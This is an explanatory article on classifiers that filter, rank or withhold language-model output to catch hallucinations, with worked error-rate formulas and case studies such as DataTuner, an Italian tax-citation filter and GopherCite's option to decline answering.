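# Classifiers that filter or correct generated text to prevent factual errors, and their limits

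## What an output filter does and how to count its errors

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The result is usually fluent and often correct, but some of it is false or has no basis in the document the model was working from. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had made up, and courts in several countries have since received many more filings like it.

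An output filter is one defence against factual errors. It leaves the language model that writes the text, the generator, unchanged, but judges the text before release and acts on the result. The filter can be a second trained model, a set of hand-written rules or a mix. The part that judges the text is the detector. It is often a classifier, a model trained to sort items into categories, here "supported" and "unsupported". Many detectors compare the text with a source, meaning the document, table or transcript that the text should reflect. Many filters first split the text into claims, single statements that can be checked one at a time, because a long text is rarely all right or all wrong.

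A filter can do four things with the detector's verdicts. It can rank several drafts and release the best one, as the DataTuner system in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (Harkous, Groves and Saffari, 2020) does with a trained classifier. It can withhold the answer, as DeepMind's question-answering system GopherCite does when a learned score is low. It can delete the flagged claims and release the rest. Or it can pass the flagged passages to a model that rewrites them to agree with the source. Ranking always gives the reader some text, even if every draft was bad. Withholding leaves the reader without an answer, deletion removes a sentence or a citation, and rewriting can introduce a new mistake.

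### Faithful and factual

Text is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. The software company Vectara gives an example on the page for its open detector, the *Hallucination Evaluation Model*. The source reads "The capital of France is Berlin" and the generated text reads "The capital of France is Paris". The detector should flag the generated text, even though it is true, because the source does not support it. If the generated text instead said that the capital of France is Berlin, a detector that only compares text with source should let it through. Such a filter therefore cannot correct for errors in the source. If a medical record contains the wrong dose, a summary that repeats that dose will pass the filter.

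Text that is true but unsupported by its source has caused more argument than text that is supported but false. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. In one example, a model wrote of the "2016" London mayoral election, and the year was right although the article never gave it. They held that such additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, since human writers often bring in background knowledge. If they are right, a faithfulness filter removes some good text by design. The loss looks small, at least for the models of the time, because annotators who checked summaries of 500 articles found that more than 90% of what the summaries had added from outside the article was wrong. Newer generators reproduce far more true facts, so the same rule probably removes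 more true text today.

There is fairly reassuring evidence that a detector built from a language model can judge faithfulness without marking text down much for contradicting facts in its training data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested this by having models turn factual, fictional and counterfactual data into sentences, which other language models scored for faithfulness. On a five-point scale, sentences from counterfactual data scored about 0.05 points lower than sentences from factual data with one judge model, and 0.18 points lower with another. Neither judge penalised sentences it classed as counterfactual more than human annotators did.

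### Why not just clean the training data?

Text generators do learn to make errors from bad training examples. The dataset behind the BBC summaries pairs each article with an opening sentence by a journalist. Maynez and colleagues point out that these sentences often contain true details that the rest of the article lacks. A generator trained on such pairs learns to add details that aren't in its source. Cleaning the dataset means removing or repairing those pairs. Researchers cleaned a well-known collection of restaurant descriptions by changing the structured data to match the human-written text.

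Cleaning the training data changes the generator itself, and so all its later outputs. It requires access to that data and a new training run. After that it adds no computation per answer, but it doesn't check whether any particular answer is correct. A filter changes only what gets released. It works even when the generator's training data is secret, but it has to run on every answer, and the generator keeps making the same errors at the same rate.

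*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a generator fitted to training text with no errors will still make some. Its running example is birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text lacks someone's birthday, the generator can't infer it from the rest of the text. Each person has one right date and 364 plausible wrong ones.

The proof uses the generator as a classifier. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Count a statement as valid if the generator gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and as an error otherwise. Then test this classifier on a mix that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors, and call its misclassification rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). The share of errors in what the generator writes satisfies

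$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The term $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, roughly how far the generator's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and ordinary training tends to make it small. So where valid statements look just like errors, the generator must produce errors. For facts like birthdays, the bound is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays.

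The result applies only to the generator after its first stage of training, and a model that always answers "I don't know" is an exception. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) also stresses that well-calibrated probabilities on rare facts can force a model to give some weight to statements it has never seen, including false ones. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), adds that there is no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly, such as references to books and articles. Made-up citations, perhaps the best-known kind of hallucination, can therefore fall outside the theorem and need another explanation. Still, dirty data is only one of several causes of errors. Harkous and colleagues report that their filter improved the text even when the data was not the root of the errors.

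The birthday argument also applies to filters, since a detector that can't look up the birthday has no advantage over the generator. Filters should work best when they can search a source that contains the right answer.

### The formula

Three numbers describe a filter in use. Prevalence, $p$, is the share of generated items that are wrong before filtering. The catch rate, $c$, is the share of wrong items that the filter flags. The false-rejection rate, $f$, is the share of correct items that it flags. Papers use "false positive" for either kind of mistake, depending on whether "positive" means good or bad text, so the terms "false rejection" (a correct item flagged) and "false acceptance" (a wrong item let through) are clearer.

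Out of all generated items, a share $p(1-c)$ is wrong and gets through, and a share $(1-p)(1-f)$ is correct and gets through. If the filter withholds or deletes everything it flags, the error rate among released items is

$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)} .$$

The denominator is the coverage, the share of items that the filter releases. A filter that ranks or corrects outputs replaces what it rejects, so the sum must also include errors in the replacements.

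Most detectors produce a score, and the filter acts on text that scores below a chosen threshold. In Vectara's *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source a Deep Dive*, scores run from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support), and the company counts anything at 0.5 or below as hallucinated, though it could have chosen a different threshold. A higher threshold flags more text, which raises both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate and lowers coverage.

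Two detectors in *HalluPeer* (2026), a test on peer reviews of scientific papers, give a feel for the trade. Experts had found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 real reviews. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B, trained further for the task, flagged 272 reviews, and all 20 were among them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, working from a prompt alone, caught 17 of the 20 and flagged only 0.3% of the clean reviews, which is three or four. If a filter withheld every flagged review, the Qwen detector would leave 889 reviews with no known error, a coverage of 77%. Claude would leave about 1,140 with three errors in them, a coverage of 98%. These are different models, so this is not literally one threshold moving up and down, but the choice has the same shape. Which one is better depends on how bad a missed error is. (Twenty out of twenty is also a small sample. It is compatible with a true catch rate in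 the mid-eighties.)

### Citations in Italian tax judgments

The formula is easiest to see on a filter with no trained detector. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) used the language model DeepSeek V3 to turn 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments into structured summaries for about $1,150. Each summary lists the laws, cases and legal principles that the judge relied on. Some of the listed references were not in the judgment, so the team added a rule-based filter to delete them.

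The filter keeps a reference to a law, a court case or an administrative document if it passes any one of three checks, tried in order. The filter first looks for the reference word for word in the judgment, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. It then uses a citation parser called Linkoln to convert the reference and those in the judgment into standard identifiers, and compares them. Finally, it looks for the document's number in the judgment, with the year within 100 characters of it. Legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or identifier, so the filter keeps one only if the words occur in the judgment and the principle is on a list of 182 that the project's experts drew up.

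Two tax-law experts then checked the output for 50 judgments, drawn at random. Of 264 citations, 31 were wrong. The filter removed 29 of these and also 7 of the 233 valid ones. That gives $p = 31/264 = 11.7\%$, $c = 29/31 = 93.5\%$ and $f = 7/233 = 3.0\%$, and so

$$\frac{0.117 \times 0.065}{0.117 \times 0.065 + 0.883 \times 0.970} \approx 0.009 .$$

The error rate fell from 11.7% to 0.9%, at 86% coverage. Both wrong citations that survived were court cases whose number and year happened to match figures in the judgment, but the court was wrong.

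This is a good result, though the catch rate slightly overstates the filter's performance. Of the 31 wrong citations, 20 were "principles", and 12 of those were concepts that appear in the judgment but are not legal principles (the model tended to list concepts such as tax residence there). These 12 were misclassified more than invented, and a list of approved principles is bound to be good at removing such errors. Excluding principles, 11 of 235 citations were wrong, and the filter caught 9 of them (82%).

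The sample is also small. The 95% interval is 0 to 2.3% for the error rate after filtering and 1.1% to 5.3% for the share of valid citations lost. Piccioli and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling whole judgments, because errors within one judgment are not independent. Scaled up to the whole collection, the point estimates imply that the filter removes about 46,000 valid citations and leaves in about 13,000 wrong ones.

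The filter checks only whether a citation appears in the judgment, not whether it matters to the legal issue at hand. Around 73% of the citations that passed the filter were on the experts' lists of relevant references. The filter also does not check the free-text parts of the summary, where about a fifth of the model's explanations of why the judge cited something did not match the judge's use of it.

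### When errors are rare

More than one citation in ten was wrong in this test. Suppose a better generator gets only one in a hundred wrong, and the filter's two rates stay the same.

| | Test sample | Same filter, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 264 | 10,000 |
| Wrong before filtering | 31 | 100 |
| Wrong and flagged | 29 | 94 |
| Correct but flagged | 7 | 297 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 24% |
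| Coverage | 86% | 96% |
| Residual error rate | 0.9% | 0.07% |

The released text is cleaner than ever, but now only about a quarter of the flags are right. In the test the filter threw out one valid citation for every four wrong ones. At 1% prevalence it throws out three valid ones for every wrong one. The share of flags that are right, which statisticians call precision, is

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f},$$

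and with these rates it drops below one half once prevalence is under about 3%. The exact figure at 1% is shaky. If the true false-rejection rate is anywhere in its interval of 1.1% to 5.3%, precision could be as high as 46% or as low as 15%.

Cleaning the data lowers $p$, which is good for the reader, but a filter used alongside this cleaning then discards more good text for each remaining error it removes.

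Precision depends on how common errors are in the text being checked, so a figure from one setting is a poor guide to another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues that for detectors in general, the catch rate and false-alarm rate, unlike precision, can carry over to a new pool of items. Its example is a detector for economic announcements, run on three pools of dates in which the share of real events was 100%, 82% and 10%. In the first pool, where every date is a real event, even a detector that picks dates by coin flip has perfect precision.

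Citation checkers for scientific papers have this problem. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested them on 2,526 references, more than half of them faulty, then estimated their precision at a conference where about 2% of references are fabricated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of the independent tools, about 16%, and it missed more than half of the bad references. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of them but rejected 16% of the good ones, so its precision would be about 10%. Because a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author, Kim and colleagues want a human to check every one.

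Precision can be high even when errors are rare, but the filter's false-rejection rate must be well below the prevalence of errors. In the peer-review test, only 1.7% of reviews contained a hallucination, yet about 17 of Claude Opus 4.7's 20 or 21 flags were correct because its false-rejection rate was 0.3%. The same model rejected 15% of good references on the citation test, so a low rate on one task may not carry over to another.

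The two rates carry over only if the items are of the same kind and only the proportion of wrong ones changes. Kim and colleagues found many ways the rates can change. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of valid references from 2021–2023 and 76% of valid references to papers from 2024–2025, since the model tends to flag papers newer than its training data. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's false-rejection rate on the same references rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, apparently because the hosted service had changed. The Italian filter's catch rate could change too. If the better generator no longer misfiles principles, the remaining errors are made-up laws and cases, and the filter caught 82% of those.

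How undecided cases are counted can shift the numbers just as much. Kim and colleagues' own citation checker gives no verdict on 14% of references. It catches 99% of the bad references if we exclude the undecided ones, but 82% if we count them as valid, as a filter that lets doubtful items through would.

### Many claims in one text

Rates per claim look harmless until the claims pile up. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, all of them correct, and the filter falsely rejects 3% of correct claims. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the answer passes untouched is

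$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54 .$$

With 50 claims, 22% of perfect answers would pass untouched. For 95% of perfect 20-claim answers to pass untouched, the false-rejection rate would have to be about 0.26% per claim, less than a tenth of the Italian filter's rate.

False acceptances add up in the same way. At a residual error rate of 0.9% per claim, a text of 20 released claims contains at least one error about 16% of the time.

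The weak assumption here is that false rejections are independent. A detector that wrongly rejects one sentence about an unusual drug will probably wrongly reject the next one too. If false rejections cluster like this, more than 54% of perfect answers pass intact, and the others lose several claims at once. In the extreme case, where the filter rejects either every claim in an answer or none, 97% pass intact.

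How much the 54% matters depends on what the filter does with a flagged claim. A filter that withholds the whole answer if any claim is flagged would suppress 46% of perfect answers. A filter that deletes only the flagged claims would remove just 3% of the correct material, but 46% of perfect answers would still lose at least one claim.

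## DataTuner: choosing among candidate texts with a trained classifier

Ranking avoids this loss because the reader always gets a complete text. DataTuner, which Harkous and colleagues built at Amazon's Alexa division in 2020, was an early system with the full design, in which a generator writes several candidates, a trained classifier checks them for errors, and a simple rule picks one. The technology is now outdated, as researchers get the same kind of text by prompting a general-purpose model. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* uses a prompt that is little more than an instruction to state all the given facts and add none. DataTuner's evaluation is more useful today than its technology, because Harkous and colleagues measured the same filter in several ways and got conflicting results.

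Ranking was an established method. Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, found it in eight of 90 papers from 2017 to 2022. Many rankers used hand-written rules to check whether each value in the record appeared in the text. Such rules fail when the record has "United Kingdom" and the text has "UK".

### From record to text

DataTuner's task is to turn a structured record into sentences that convey everything in the record and nothing else. Its developers used four datasets. Cleaned E2E describes restaurants, ViGGO describes video games, and WebNLG covers facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The hardest, LDC2017T10, pairs sentences from news and weblogs with graphs of who does what to whom.

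DataTuner generates text with the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is trained further on pairs of records and texts to continue a record with a description. Each piece of the input also has a label for its type of data, such as a price or a name. The system writes using beam search, extending several candidate texts word by word and keeping only the five most probable.

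The classifier is RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar in size to the generator that researchers often adapt for classification. It reads the record and a candidate text together and assigns one of five labels: accurate, omission, repetition, hallucination or value error. Training it takes thousands of texts with known errors, which a program made by adding errors to the human-written descriptions used to train the generator.

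Take a record for a pub called The Vaults, with Italian food, high prices, an average rating, a riverside location near Rainbow Vegetarian Café and a "no" under family-friendly. An accurate text might be: "The Vaults is a riverside pub near Rainbow Vegetarian Café that serves Italian food. Its prices are high and its rating is average. It is not child-friendly." The program could damage it like this:

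| Label | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Deletes the shortest sentence | "It is not child-friendly" disappears |
| Repetition | Copies a random sentence to another place | "Its prices are high and its rating is average" appears twice |
| Hallucination | Inserts a sentence from another record's text | "It has cheap sushi" appears in the middle |
| Value error | Replaces a value with another from the same record | "serves Italian food" becomes "serves average food" |

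The value swap is random, so it could also produce "Its prices are riverside". Even such absurd examples are useful, because generators of the time made similar errors. An earlier system wrote that an airport in New York State "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", a Pakistani politician.

Once the five candidates are complete, DataTuner ranks those labeled "accurate" first and uses the generator's probabilities to break ties. If no candidate earns the label, it keeps the generator's top-ranked candidate. Harkous and colleagues also tried applying the classifier at every step of the search, but the gain was negligible and the computation required grew with the length of the text.

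### Four measurements of one filter

The table shows how well the classifier did on synthetic errors and against expert labels, and the share of accurate texts before and after ranking. F1 combines the catch rate and precision into one number, averaged here over the five labels.

| Dataset | F1 on synthetic errors | Agreement with experts | Accurate according to the classifier | Accurate according to crowdworkers |
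|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDC2017T10 | 97% | 90.8% | 70.5% → 81.8% (+11.3) | 77.3% → 78.0% (+0.7) |
| WebNLG | 97% | 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.7% (+10.3) | 80.0% → 84.0% (+4.0) |
| Cleaned E2E | 98% | 89.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% (+0.3) | 90.7% → 92.0% (+1.3) |
| ViGGO | 98% | 92.5% | 92.8% → 97.2% (+4.4) | 82.7% → 86.0% (+3.3) |

The experts were two of the developers, who labelled 120 texts per dataset. They chose the sample to balance accurate and inaccurate texts, so guessing would score about 50% and agreement around 90% is a good result. In normal use, inaccurate texts are rarer, so a smaller share of the classifier's flags would be correct. This matters less for a ranker than for a filter that withholds text, because a ranker that wrongly rejects one text can pick another candidate.

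The last two columns are harder to reconcile. On LDC2017T10, the classifier's labels show a gain of 11.3 points, while the crowdworkers' labels show 0.7. The crowdworkers judged 150 texts per dataset, so 0.7 points is one text. Across all four datasets, they judged 14 more texts out of 600 to be accurate with ranking, a gain of 2.3 points. The classifier's labels show an average gain of 6.6 points, nearly three times as much.

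Some of this could be due to errors in the crowd's ratings. Three workers compared each text with a human-written reference, which may itself be wrong, and careless ratings make any real gain look smaller. But the same workers rated DataTuner without its classifier 18.6 points above the best earlier system on LDC2017T10, so they could detect a large difference. A true gain of 11 points would probably have changed their ratings of more than one text. More detailed labels on the generator's input raised crowd-rated accuracy by 8.6 points on LDC2017T10 and 8.0 on WebNLG, well above what the classifier added.

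### Why a filter should not grade its own results

Imagine a classifier that ignores the text and labels each candidate "accurate" at random, seven times out of ten. Without ranking, 70% of the released texts have the label. With five candidates to choose from, the share becomes

$$1 - 0.3^5 \approx 99.8\% ,$$

and the texts are no better than before. Ranking by a score raises that score whether or not the score measures anything.

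DataTuner's classifier performs far better than chance, but two kinds of error make its own results look better than they are. It replaces some correct texts, and each replacement counts as a gain. It also accepts some wrong replacements, and searching for a text that passes favours the errors it can't detect. For example, suppose the generator's first choice fails and 80% of the alternatives are wrong. If a classifier catches 90% of wrong texts and falsely rejects 10% of correct ones, 31% of the alternatives it accepts will still be wrong.

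Harkous and colleagues recognized this problem in other systems. They pointed out that two rivals ranked their candidates with hand-written rules and so should be expected to score well on those rules. On ViGGO, 90.9% of the rival's texts and 74.5% of DataTuner's were accurate according to the rules, compared with 92.8% and 97.2% according to the classifier. Each system won on the measure it had used for ranking. Adding the classifier lowered DataTuner's score on the rules from 82.3% to 74.5%. The crowd preferred DataTuner, 86.0% to 80.7%, but the difference of eight texts is too small to settle the matter. The experts' labels are better evidence for the classifier, since they matched it in 92.5% of cases and the rules in 88.3%.

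So the classifier was probably the more accurate one on other systems' texts, but it was unreliable on texts it had helped to select. A fair test needs human raters, or at least a detector that wasn't used in the selection. The same caution applies when vendors evaluate commercial products with their own detectors.

### When every candidate is wrong

After ranking, 18.2% of the LDC2017T10 texts still failed the classifier. All five candidates must have failed in each of these cases, since one passing candidate would have been enough. If candidates failed independently at the 29.5% rate of the generator's first choices, all five would fail about 0.2% of the time. Candidates from one beam search tend to differ by only a few words, so they often share the same mistake.

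A larger beam helps only if it produces meaningfully different candidates. Otherwise the system has to do something besides ranking, and Harkous and colleagues suggested using the classifier's labels to decide whether to use a text at all. On LDC2017T10, withholding every text that failed this check would leave 81.8% coverage.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) found the same limit in news summaries in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*. They had crowdworkers check five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles. Only 107 articles had both correct and incorrect candidates. For the other 93, the candidates were all correct or all incorrect, so ranking them could not change whether the chosen summary was correct.

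### Using an entailment model instead

Falke and colleagues did not train a detector on errors. They used existing entailment models, classifiers that judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If $N(d,s)$ is the model's probability that source sentence $d$ entails summary sentence $s$, a summary $S$ with $n$ sentences scores

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j) ,$$

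where $D$ is the article. The maximum is there because one supporting source sentence is enough, and the average is there because every summary sentence needs support. Both choices have a cost. A sentence that fuses facts from two places may get no credit, and several well-supported sentences can hide a false one.

On the 107 articles where ranking could matter, the summarizer's first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time. The best of five entailment models, based on BERT (a predecessor of RoBERTa), cut this to 28.0%, fixing 25 summaries and spoiling 10. Two of the models made things worse. Another, called ESIM, gave a small improvement here, but on 100 fresh articles the share of wrong summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Three summaries could easily be chance, though there is certainly no sign of a benefit. (The BERT model wasn't available for that test.)

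One failure involved an article reporting that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection just after his death. A candidate sentence stated that the house "was built for inspection", and all five models gave this at least a 96% probability of being supported. Nearly every word in that sentence also appears in the article. Falke and colleagues suspected that the models relied on this overlap and that their training text differed too much from news.

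FactCC, a detector from the software company Salesforce, addressed the second problem by training on errors made artificially from news articles. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, took sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles and swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed a "not". In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". For correct examples, they left sentences unchanged or translated them into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. This produced about a million examples at very little cost.

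On 503 summary sentences from real systems, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74%, which is the average of its accuracy on correct sentences and its accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%. The same model trained on existing entailment or fact-checking data scored about 52%. This is a strong case for training on synthetic errors made from the right kind of text, though a classifier with 74% accuracy is still a weak filter. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot at once but are hard to produce with swapping rules.

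### The kind of text matters

Entailment models did much better on restaurant descriptions. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, turned each fact in a record into a plain sentence and ran an existing RoBERTa entailment model in both directions. If the text doesn't entail a fact, it has left that fact out, and if the facts together don't entail the text, it has added something. Given a record that calls Blue Spice a riverside pub and the text "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area", the method detects that the text omits "pub" and invents the claim about kids.

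They compared this method with three other checkers on 200 human-written descriptions and 400 texts from versions of one generator, TGen, all labelled by experts. Their own method was right on 70.0% of the human texts and 97.8% of the TGen texts. Accuracy alone is misleading here because the published rates imply that 80 of the human texts were wrong but only 38 of the TGen texts, so a checker that passed everything would be right on 90.5% of the TGen texts. The catch and false-rejection rates below are calculated from the same figures.

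| Checker | Human texts: caught / falsely rejected | System texts: caught / falsely rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 55% / 9% | 100% / 0% |
| Hand-written patterns | 100% / 19% | 100% / 0.6% |
| TGen's own trained ranker | 98% / 93% | 100% / 80% |
| Entailment in both directions | 63% / 25% | 95% / 2% |

Every checker rejected a larger share of good texts when people had written them, and two also missed many more errors in human texts. Dušek and Kasner attribute this to people phrasing things in more ways than TGen did. An entailment model may reject "adult-only" for a restaurant whose record only marks it as not family-friendly. As generators come to write more like people, a filter tested on stiff machine text is likely to become less accurate even if nobody changes it, so its old accuracy figure may be too high.

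TGen's trained ranker flagged nearly everything, so it would be useless for deciding which texts to withhold. It could still help with ranking if it gave worse scores to worse texts, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

### What later work kept of synthetic errors

The strongest evidence against training on simple synthetic errors came a year after DataTuner, in Goyal and Durrett's *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021). They trained detectors on swaps like FactCC's and on low-ranked outputs of a paraphrasing model, which often contain mistakes. The detectors scored 91% to 98% on new synthetic examples, but 64% to 77% on real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled, they scored 51% to 54%, barely better than guessing. The BBC summarizer mostly invented new material, which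 swapping names does not imitate. Training on just 2,000 human-labelled BBC summaries raised the BBC scores to between 66% and 79%. But the best of those detectors scored only 56% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so training on real errors from one setting doesn't necessarily work for another.

DataTuner's drop from synthetic to expert-labelled texts was much smaller. This may be because its texts were short and its generator was trained on the same descriptions that the program altered to make the synthetic texts.

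The next step was to train detectors on mistakes that models had made themselves. Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, had summarizers of several sizes write 1.4 million summaries, which a very large language model then labelled. To compare this with older methods, they trained the same detector on 100,000 examples of each kind, all from CNN and Daily Mail articles. They measured the chance that the detector would score a random correct summary above a random wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. Training on FactCC's examples gave 81% on CNN and Daily Mail articles but 65% on BBC ones, while TrueTeacher's gave 86% on both. Human-made entailment examples alone gave 81% and 85%, so on BBC articles the detector did worse with FactCC's swaps than with no synthetic errors. Training on the swaps and the entailment examples together raised the BBC figure to 81%.

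More realistic errors aren't always better training material, however. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, moved DataTuner's classifier inside the generator. A "critic" checks the text after each word, and the system picks the next word $y_i$ by the sum

$$\ln P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) + \lambda \ln P(c \mid y_{\leq i}, x) ,$$

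where $x$ is the record, $c$ means "the text so far matches the record" and $\lambda$ sets the critic's influence. The simplest critic learned from texts whose last word a program had replaced at random. In a blind check of 100 WebNLG texts, experts found major hallucinations in 40 without a critic and 30 with this one. Critics trained on the generator's own likely words only got it down to 37. Perhaps many of those words were acceptable alternatives, so that labelling them as errors taught the critic the wrong lesson. All the critics scored at least 92% on their synthetic tests, which told the researchers little about which would help. And the system considers only the five likeliest next words, so it shares the ranker's limit: if none of them is right, the critic can't supply one.

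Recent detectors mix sources of training data. *PrefixNLI* (2025) combines real mistakes from the TrueTeacher summaries with subtle errors that GPT-4 was prompted to write, which gives control over the types of error. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to mathematical problems. The detector transferred well to other generators but less well to code. *XQDT* (2026), on mismatches between data and text, includes baselines that prompt general models such as GPT-5.1 instead of training a detector.

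Detectors are still trained on planted errors where real ones are rare. The Qwen detector in *HalluPeer* was trained only on errors that a language model had inserted into peer reviews. It missed no real hallucinations but flagged many clean reviews.

Synthetic errors have been less reliable for testing models than for training them. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, the best model on its synthetic errors, reached an F1 of only 10.6% at finding the faulty sentence in 147 cases drawn from real newspaper corrections. Part of the difficulty is that many of these cases require background knowledge. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of medical text, recommends training on synthetic examples but testing on real ones, and finds that few of the studies it covers do so.

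## GopherCite: declining to answer when a learned score is low

A ranker has to output one of its candidate answers even when all of them are wrong. GopherCite, which DeepMind presented in 2022, can answer "I don't know" instead. Chatbots that search the web and cite their sources are now common, so GopherCite is mainly of historical interest, but its evaluation clearly shows the benefits and drawbacks of declining to answer.

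### An answer with its evidence

GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and shows the resulting pages, one at a time, to a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The model writes an answer followed by a page title and a quotation. For a question about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, it answers "A Great Dane dog" and quotes a sentence that mentions "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". While the model writes a quotation, the software can block any word that would not continue a passage on the page. This keeps the quotations genuine, but they may still fail to support the answer.

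The detector is a reward model, a second language model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) paid raters to compare pairs of answers. The raters marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they picked the better answer. The reward model learned from 33,242 comparisons to give the preferred answer a higher score. Like the raters, it receives the quotation but not the rest of the page. A program generated about a sixth of the comparisons from a fact-checking dataset, some by pairing a claim with random sentences as evidence.

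In use, GopherCite writes up to 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If that score is below a fixed threshold, the user sees "I don't know".

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 short factual questions that people had typed into Google and 121 requests for explanations from a Reddit forum. The table shows the share of answers that human raters found both supported and plausible. Each figure comes from the best version of the generator for that set.

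| | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no ranking | 50% | 46% |
| Best of several answers | 80% | 67% |
| Best of several, answering 70% of questions | just over 90% | just over 80% |

Ranking produced most of the improvement without leaving any question unanswered. Refusing to answer some questions then added 10 points on the factual questions and 13 on the explanations. People judged the quality, so this evaluation avoids DataTuner's problem of using a filter to evaluate its own results. However, the samples are small. The 90% score on factual questions is based on about 80 answers, so its margin of error is five or six points. Human-written answers scored lower on the same factual questions, at 83.5%, but they had to cover every question.

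The threshold also rejects good answers. Out of 100 factual questions, GopherCite has a good answer to 80. When it answers only 70 of them, it gives 63 good answers, so the 30 refusals withhold 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. For explanations, the 30 refusals withhold 11 good answers and 19 bad ones. The filter rejects more good answers on factual questions because the generator is better at them, which is the prevalence effect again.

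### The reject option

Researchers call this approach selective prediction, and the option to refuse is the reject option. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for trading errors against refusals. In a simple version, a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, giving it is worth $q - L(1-q)$ on average, so the system should answer when

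$$q \geq \frac{L}{1+L} .$$

If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

GopherCite's score is not a probability, so we can't apply the rule to it directly. Instead, we can try many thresholds and plot the accuracy of the released answers against coverage. If the score is useful, accuracy rises as coverage falls, whereas refusing at random would give a flat curve.

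We can use the curve to work out when a stricter threshold is worthwhile. On the factual questions, lowering coverage from 100% to 70% removes 17 good answers and 13 bad ones per 100 questions, so it helps only if a bad answer does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. That is surely true for medical advice, but perhaps not for trivia.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare systems that can decline to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions where its confidence was highest.

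### Judging the question before there is an answer

GopherCite has to write and score its answers before it can decline, whereas a 2026 detector called HALT runs before the model has written anything. As a language model processes a question, each of its layers turns the words into long lists of numbers called activations. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HALT*, trained a small network to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly from the question's activations at a middle layer. They trained it on the model's own answers to test questions, which GPT-4o had marked right or wrong. The detector needs less than a thousandth of the computation needed to generate one token (a word or part of a word).

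The middle layers may carry signs of uncertainty that the last layers discard as they compute the next word. Detectors trained on a late-middle layer did better than those trained on the final layer, which gives this hypothesis some support.

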